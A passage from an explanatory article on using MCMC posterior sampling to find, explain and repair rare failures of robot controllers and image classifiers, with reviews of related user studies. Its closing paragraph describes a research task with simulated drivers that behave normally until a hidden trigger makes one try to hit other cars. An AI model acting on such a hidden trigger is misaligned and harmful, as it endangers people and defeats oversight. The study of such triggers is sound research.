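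More widely spread starting points would probably have exposed this failure. But Matsui Smola also proves that no finite list of checks can guarantee convergence, even if the tester knows the result of every check exactly. In practice, many checks compare averages between chains, or between the early and late parts of one chain, because the correct averages are unknown. The proof applies even to stronger checks, which compare the chain's average of some quantity with its correct value. With $m$ such checks, one can divide the inputs into $m+2$ regions, then make some regions more probable and others less so. Keeping the $m$ averages and the total probability the same imposes only $m+1$ conditions on these $m+2$ changes, so some wrong distribution always passes every check.

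This worst case doesn't mean that chains passing the checks are usually wrong. Extra checks are still useful if they concern something the tester cares about, such as which side the wind comes from.

The batch of ordinary runs that RoCUS uses to set its tolerance provides another check. In 10,000 random winds, about 27 would fall in the band around the target, roughly half from each side, so the tester would see that the chain had missed one side. If the behaviour were a thousand times rarer, the batch would probably contain no examples.

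### Helping the chain to cross

A chain can mix small steps with occasional large ones, such as fresh draws from the prior. In the wind example, about one fresh draw in 800 would take the chain to the other peak. That is about the same rate as random sampling, so fresh draws help little with very rare behaviours. A tester who suspects a symmetry can do much better by proposing the mirror image, $-x$, which the chain would always accept.

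Without a symmetry, the program has to find the modes first and then design jumps between them. Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon (2025), in *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions*, explain that jumps get harder as the number of variables grows, even if the locations of the modes are known. Suppose the target is a bell curve, and the program draws proposals from another with the same centre and 10% more variance. By their formula, this makes the chain about 4 times slower with 30 variables and nearly $10^{25}$ times slower with 1,200.

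Parallel tempering runs several chains at once on flattened versions of the target and lets them exchange inputs, without requiring the locations of the modes. Flattening only the match with the requested behaviour, and not the prior, is the same as widening the tolerance. For the wind, the tester could run chains with tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.5. At 3.5, the weight at zero is less than a third below that of the peaks, so the chain crosses between them easily.

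Every few steps, the program proposes that two chains with neighbouring tolerances swap their current inputs. If the chain with the stricter tolerance $\sigma_1$ is a distance $d_1$ from the target behaviour, and the chain with the looser tolerance $\sigma_2$ is a distance $d_2$ from it, the acceptance ratio is

$$r=\exp\!\left[\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma_1^2}-\frac{1}{2\sigma_2^2}\right)\left(d_1^2-d_2^2\right)\right].$$

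The program always accepts the swap if the looser chain's input is closer to the target. Winds from the other side can then pass down from chain to chain until they reach the strictest one. Swaps need no new runs of the robot, but four chains need four times as many runs as one. *Bayesian inference for hidden Markov models under genuine multimodality* (2026) describes how to check the exchange by counting round trips from the strictest chain to the loosest and back.

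*Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions* (2009) gives an example with two modes where tempering stays fast while ordinary Metropolis-Hastings becomes extremely slow. But tempering works poorly when the modes have different widths. Suppose two modes are equally probable under the posterior, but one is half as wide in each of 30 coordinates. Flattening the target by taking the square root of every weight reduces the narrow mode's share to about 1/33,000 of the wide one's, so the flattened chain will rarely find it. *Time-complexity of sampling from a multimodal distribution using sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) cites a proof that such differences can make tempering exponentially slower as the number of variables grows.

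Park (2026), in *Modular Markov chain Monte Carlo with application to multimodal sampling*, divides the inputs into regions and runs a separate chain in each. When a chain proposes a move into another region, the program blocks the move but records how likely the chain would have been to make it. These crossing rates give the regions' relative weights. If chains would move from region A to region B on 2% of steps and from B to A on 1%, B has twice the weight of A. The tester still has to choose sensible regions, which is difficult when nobody knows what is missing. Park also combines the method with tempering so that crossings occur often enough to measure.

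### When the search finds nothing

When a search returns no examples of a behaviour, the model may never behave that way on realistic inputs, the chain may have failed to find the inputs that cause it, or the prior may be unable to produce those inputs.

A tester can check the chain by planting the behaviour in a copy of the model and searching for it, as Booth and colleagues did with a digit classifier they had deliberately made uncertain. Their planted behaviour was common, so planting a rare one would be a harder and more informative test. In the arena, for example, the tester could alter a controller so that it jerks in only one layout in 10,000. If the search misses this fault, its failure to find other behaviour that rare is little evidence that such behaviour is absent.

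Planting a fault won't reveal a gap in the prior. Ordinary CLEVR scenes contain no cones, so even a perfect sampler searching them would never show that the classifier mistakes cones for cubes. To find such a gap, the tester has to look at draws from the prior and ask what will occur in use but is missing from them.

Independent draws from the prior can show that a behaviour is rare. If it occurs at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing no instance in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% when $p=3/n$. So after $n$ runs without an instance, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$ (the "rule of three").

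The learned arm controller made no misleading motions on 2,000 targets, so the limit is 0.15% if the targets were independent draws from the prior. A robot that makes 10,000 reaches a day could still make up to 15 misleading motions. But Zhou and colleagues don't say how they chose the targets. If a Markov chain produced them, the rule doesn't apply, because successive targets would be similar and the chain would favour some targets over others.

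The result also depends on the definition of a misleading motion, which counts only how far the hand strays onto the wrong side of the divider. A hand that stops halfway or wavers scores zero if it stays on the correct side, even though an onlooker might find it confusing.

A careful tester would use both random draws and a chain that searches for the behaviour. The chain is more likely to find a very rare behaviour, but if it finds nothing, it does not limit the behaviour's possible rate as well as random draws do.

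### What better sampling can't fix

Even a perfect sampler searches only for the behaviour that someone has named, though its examples may reveal something else by luck. Researchers searching for straight paths also found that the imitation network drives close to obstacles, but only because they noticed it in the pictures. A search for jerky motion in a home robot won't reveal that the robot blocks the doorway while it works, unless this happens to appear in the samples and somebody notices.

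The prior may also be wrong for the place where the system is used. In the invented New York example, pedestrians had 3,000 times the weight of farm animals among the car's swerves. If the company then sold the car in a farming region where animals are 10,000 times as common and pedestrians a tenth as common, animals would have about 33 times the weight of pedestrians. The tester could reweight the old samples to match the new region, but a few hundred samples from New York would probably contain no animals. Zhou and colleagues keep the prior separate from the controller partly for this reason, so that a tester can repeat the audit with a different prior before the car is sold in a new region.

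The simulator can be wrong too. In the arena, a robot that hits an obstacle slides along it without friction, while a real one might stop or tip over. A tester can replay some of the sampled situations on a real robot, and for driving, Zhou and colleagues suggest using props instead of other cars. These replays would show which simulated problems are real, but not which real problems the simulator leaves out. To find those, the tester needs some real trials chosen without the simulator.

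Booth and colleagues compare their method to ordinary software testing, where finding no faults doesn't mean there are none. They worry that designers and users might develop "inordinate trust" in a model if the search finds nothing bad. They had no way to estimate how much of the level set their samples covered, and left this to future work. Until coverage can be estimated, a tester who reports a clean result should at least state which prior and behaviour function were used, how many chains were run, and how rare a planted fault the search could find.

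## What can be done with the examples once they are found?

A sampled scene shows that a classifier makes a mistake, but not what in the scene causes it. Booth and colleagues looked for the cause in the CLEVR scene of cubes and cylinders that the classifier rated 97.1% likely to contain one sphere. They first made a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much it seems to matter for the answer. They used SmoothGrad, a method that averages the classifier's gradients over many noisy copies of the picture. The map highlighted a small red cylinder. When they deleted this cylinder from the scene description and rendered the scene again, the classifier's probability of "one sphere" fell to 0.1%.

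They did the same with the scene of three cylinders and two spheres that the classifier labelled as containing one cube. The map highlighted the shiny red cylinder at the front, and removing it lowered the classifier's confidence from 93.5% to 29.0%. This time they also removed each of the other objects in turn, and none had as large an effect. That comparison matters because removing any object changes how crowded the scene is, which could lower the confidence by itself. A confidence of 29.0% is far too high for a scene with no cubes, so the cylinder doesn't account for the whole mistake.

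The removal test is stronger evidence than the map because it directly measures the effect of the object. The map uses gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes to the pixels, and that effect can be small even when the object matters a great deal. The removal test also needs only the renderer and the classifier's output, while the map needs the classifier's gradients.

In another example, the saliency map and the object-removal test disagreed. The classifier wrongly predicted one sphere in a scene that included cones. The map mainly highlighted a red cone and a blue cylinder, but removing either one did not change the prediction. The actual cause was a grey cone that the map had marked only faintly, so a developer who trusted the map would have studied the wrong objects.

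Removal is easy in CLEVR because the program has a list of objects. A handwritten digit has no such list, and erasing part of it may leave a shape that nobody would write. The test also doesn't show which property of the cylinder misled the classifier, but a tester could find out by changing the cylinder's colour, material and size one at a time.

### When removing one thing is not enough

Removing objects one at a time can miss a cause when another object can take its place. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, give an example with a simulated car that steers between obstacles and crashes into obstacle 6. Either obstacles 3, 5 and 6 or obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are enough to cause this crash on an otherwise empty track. The car still crashes if only obstacle 1 or only obstacle 3 is removed, because one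 of these sets remains. Removing both obstacles prevents the crash.

They distinguish two kinds of explanation. Let $E$ be all the obstacles, and let $o(A)$ be the outcome when only the obstacles in $A$ are on the track.

- A **sufficient explanation** is a set $S$ with $o(S)=o(E)$. It reproduces the crash on its own.
- A **necessary explanation** is a set $N$ with $o(E\setminus N)\neq o(E)$. Taking it away changes the outcome.

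Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of either would work. In the example, {3, 5, 6} is a sufficient explanation and {1, 3} is a necessary one. A developer can get more examples of the crash by keeping a sufficient set fixed and varying everything else, but needs a necessary set to learn what would have prevented the crash.

Both definitions are weaker than their names suggest. A sufficient set causes the crash when the other obstacles are absent, but adding a new obstacle might send the car along a different path. Because $o$ records which obstacle the car hits, removing a necessary set may only replace one crash with another.

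With 19 obstacles there are over 500,000 possible sets, and checking each one takes a simulation. Yaacov and colleagues therefore start by trying to remove 50 random sets of obstacles. They rank each obstacle by the size of the smallest set that included it and changed the outcome, then remove obstacles in that order until the outcome changes. Finally, they put back any whose removal wasn't needed to change the outcome. They tested this on neural-network controllers in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles, and ruled out removing the obstacle that the car had hit. The method always needed fewer runs than trying sets in order of size. On one wide track it cut the number of runs from 264 to 60, but on a curved road in the other simulator only from 340 to 324.

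They also used necessary explanations to find the smallest change to a scene that avoids the crash. Moving only the obstacles in a necessary set usually stayed closer to the original scene than random search or an earlier method called DeCaF. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42 with necessary sets, 1.03 with random search and 0.67 with DeCaF. In the simpler simulator, random search also avoided the crash every time, so the explanations made the changes smaller there without improving the success rate.

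This analysis explains one crash at a time, so it could be applied to each crash that a sampler finds. If the same kind of obstacle kept appearing in the explanations, the developer would have found a pattern rather than an accident of one layout. At 500 runs per crash, explaining 100 sampled crashes would take 50,000 runs, or 6 to 15 hours at the speeds of the RoCUS experiments.

### Repairing the design

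After a system's failures are found, the system still needs to be repaired. One possible repair for a classifier, which Booth and colleagues suggest, is to add the sampled mistakes to the training data with the right labels. Zhou and colleagues repaired their robot arm controller by hand after they saw a pattern in the samples. Dawson and Fan automate the repair by sampling designs as well as failures.

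The program draws failures as described earlier, giving conditions $y$ the weight $p(y)\,e^{J(x,y)}$, where $J$ is the cost when the design $x$ meets them. It draws designs from

$$p(x\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\propto p(x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(x,y_i)\Big).$$

A design gets more weight if it does well on average in the failures found so far. The prior $p(x)$ gives little or no weight to designs that nobody could build.

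The program starts with five or ten designs and as many sets of conditions. In each round, it moves the designs a few steps along their Markov chains, picks the best one, and then moves the conditions towards failures of that design. It has to alternate because a repaired design can handle every failure found so far and still have others that nobody has looked for.

Dawson and Fan tried this on five systems, including the pushing arm.

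| System | What the program designs | What varies | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Paths of 6 or 12 searching robots | Paths of 10 or 20 hiding robots | A hider escapes |
| Drone formation | Paths of 5 or 10 drones | Wind and the strength of radio links | The group loses contact |
| Power grid | Generator settings for 14 or 57 nodes | The state of 20 or 80 power lines | Voltage or power exceeds a limit |
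| F-16 jet | A controller that avoids the ground | Altitude, angles and rotation at the start | The jet crashes |
| Pushing arm | A controller for the push | The object's properties and measurement errors | The object falls over or doesn't move |

The sampling method was compared with a local search that also alternates between failures and designs but simply follows the gradient. The final designs were then tested on 100,000 sets of conditions drawn from the prior. For the drones and the power grid, the local search's final design handled all the failures the search had found, but the random draws included many much worse cases. The failures found by sampling accurately represented the worst cases, whether or not the sampler used gradients. Sampling also produced much better designs for the drones. For the power grid, its designs cost more in good conditions but failed less badly in poor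 ones.

Dawson and Fan also compared random-walk Metropolis with MALA, the sampler that takes one gradient step at a time. They report that using gradients roughly halved the number of rounds and lowered the final cost by up to a factor of ten. But calculating the gradients made each run take two to three times as long, so halving the rounds would save little or no time. The advantage of using gradients was larger on the bigger problems.

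The paper supports the use of gradients with a theorem that, under certain conditions, the number of steps MALA needs grows no faster than about the square of the number of variables. The full bound in the appendix also contains the factor $e^{40LR^2}$, where $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the cost can change and $R$ is the radius outside which the prior must fall off steeply. If $L$ and $R$ are both 1, this factor is about $2\times10^{17}$, so the theorem is of little use for predicting how long a real repair will take.

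### What RADIUM changed

*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) extended the method to robots that steer by camera. Its renderer provides gradients, so the program can trace how moving a car or obstacle changes the image, the controller's response and the final cost. Computing these gradients increased the time for one simulated run at an intersection from 2.2 to 6.7 seconds.

They also added a threshold $J^*$ above which a run counts as a failure. The weight of a set of conditions becomes

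$$p(y)\,e^{-h(J^*-J(x,y))}, \qquad h(z)=\begin{cases} z & \text{if } z>0\\ e^{z}-1 & \text{if } z\le 0.\end{cases}$$

Under the new rule, a run that falls short of the threshold loses weight quickly, but the most severe possible failure gets only $e$, or about 2.7, times the weight of a run that just reaches it. In the 2023 version, a failure got 22,000 times the weight of another whose cost was ten units lower. The new rule makes a few extreme failures less likely to outweigh the common ones, much as the sigmoid does in RoCUS. A similar threshold applies to the designs, and their prior now favours controllers close to the original.

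Gradients were less reliable with camera images, which change abruptly when one object moves in front of another and can make the gradient badly wrong. With cameras, local gradient search did no better than a search without gradients. MALA did better, probably because its Metropolis test can reject steps based on bad gradients.

### Does the repair hold on new cases?

A repaired controller should do well on the failures used to repair it, so a fair test needs conditions that the program has not used. Dawson and colleagues ran this test with a one-tenth-scale model racing car that uses a depth camera to drive among other cars. They drew new conditions from the prior and counted how often each controller failed.

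| Controller | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

The repair clearly worked in simulation, where it reduced failures from 44 to 6. The real trials also favoured the repair, with one failure instead of five, but there were too few of them to be conclusive. If the two controllers were equally reliable, a gap at least this large in the repair's favour would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

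The real trials are more informative about the simulator. If the original controller really failed in 4.4% of runs, fewer than one in 500 sets of 20 trials would have five failures. The simulator must therefore have made the car look safer than it was.

New draws from the prior will usually miss rare failures, so a tester should also start new chains against the repaired controller. The program partly does this by updating its failures in every round, but those chains continue from the earlier ones and may stay near the same kinds of failure.

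A repair can also lower the failure rate by making the robot do less. In one simulated test, a car was supposed to overtake two others on a motorway. The repaired controller drove less aggressively and avoided the risky overtaking. That may be the right decision, but the failure rate doesn't measure how often the car still completes its task.

### Do examples help people understand a model?

Bayes-TrEx and RoCUS both aim to give people a more accurate idea of what a system will do, but neither paper reports a user study. The closest evidence on whether this works comes from experiments in which researchers chose the examples in other ways.

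In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked 631 people to predict how an image classifier would label photographs. Each question offered two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole". Some participants also saw two example photographs of each class, saliency maps, or both. Bayesian Teaching chooses the examples by simulating a learner and favouring those that would lead the learner to the classifier's answer.

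The table compares 76 people who saw only the photograph and the labels with 66 who also saw helpful examples and maps.

| Correct predictions | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answers they would. The explanations made them better at predicting its mistakes but slightly worse at predicting its correct answers.

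The overall gain depends on an unusual mix of questions, two-thirds of which the classifier got wrong. If people reacted the same way to a classifier that is right 90% of the time, they would correctly predict about 80% of its answers without explanations and 75% with them. On these figures, the explanations improve people's overall accuracy only if the classifier is wrong more than about 36% of the time. They could still be worthwhile below that rate if missing a mistake does more harm than a false alarm.

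Most of the improvement in spotting mistakes came from the maps. Across all the groups, adding examples made no significant difference to people's predictions. Helpful examples did better than random ones when the classifier was right, but not when it was wrong. This is discouraging for audits, which often use examples to reveal mistakes. However, the examples in the experiment were ordinary training pictures, and the program chose new ones for each photograph, already knowing the classifier's answer. A developer who studies posterior samples sees the model's actual mistakes and has to apply what they learn to new cases without further hints.

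Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019). They gave 147 people a summary of an artificial agent's choices and asked them to predict its actions in nine new situations. The study used two agents, one that chose drugs for simulated HIV patients and one that moved across a grid of coloured squares. Some summaries were designed for a learner who copies the agent's action from the most similar situation, and others for a learner who works out the agent's goal.

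For the HIV agent, people were right 45% of the time with the first kind of summary and 33% with the second, compared with 25% for guessing. Most said they had compared the new patients with the examples. For the grid, people were right 38% and 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Those who said they had worked out the agent's goal in the grid were right 66% of the time, while those who said they had looked for similar cases were right 27% of the time.

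The best examples depend on how people reason about them, which a posterior sampler doesn't take into account. The study had no group without a summary, so it shows which summary worked better but not how much either helped. People did much worse than the simulated learners, which scored between 67% and 100% on the same questions when given the summaries made for them.

Other studies have tested people on easier tasks. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment with HIGHLIGHTS, a program that selects video clips of the moments when an agent's choice matters most. People who watched these clips were better at judging which of three Pac-Man agents was the most skilled than people who watched other summaries. But someone can recognise the most skilled agent without being able to predict when it will fail.

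Posterior samples could mislead people about how often a system fails, because every sample shows the failure, however rare it is. Participants in Yang and colleagues' study already expected too many mistakes on the questions that the classifier got right. People who see sampled failures should therefore also see an estimate of how common such failures are, or some ordinary runs for comparison.

The task in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) could be used to test behaviour sampling directly. Its simulated drivers behave normally until a hidden trigger occurs, such as being in a certain lane above another car. One of them then tries to hit other cars, and participants have to work out the trigger. One group could study posterior samples of the collisions, another the same number of random runs, and a third the most extreme runs. The groups could then be compared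 by how many people found the trigger and how well they predicted what the driver would do in new traffic.
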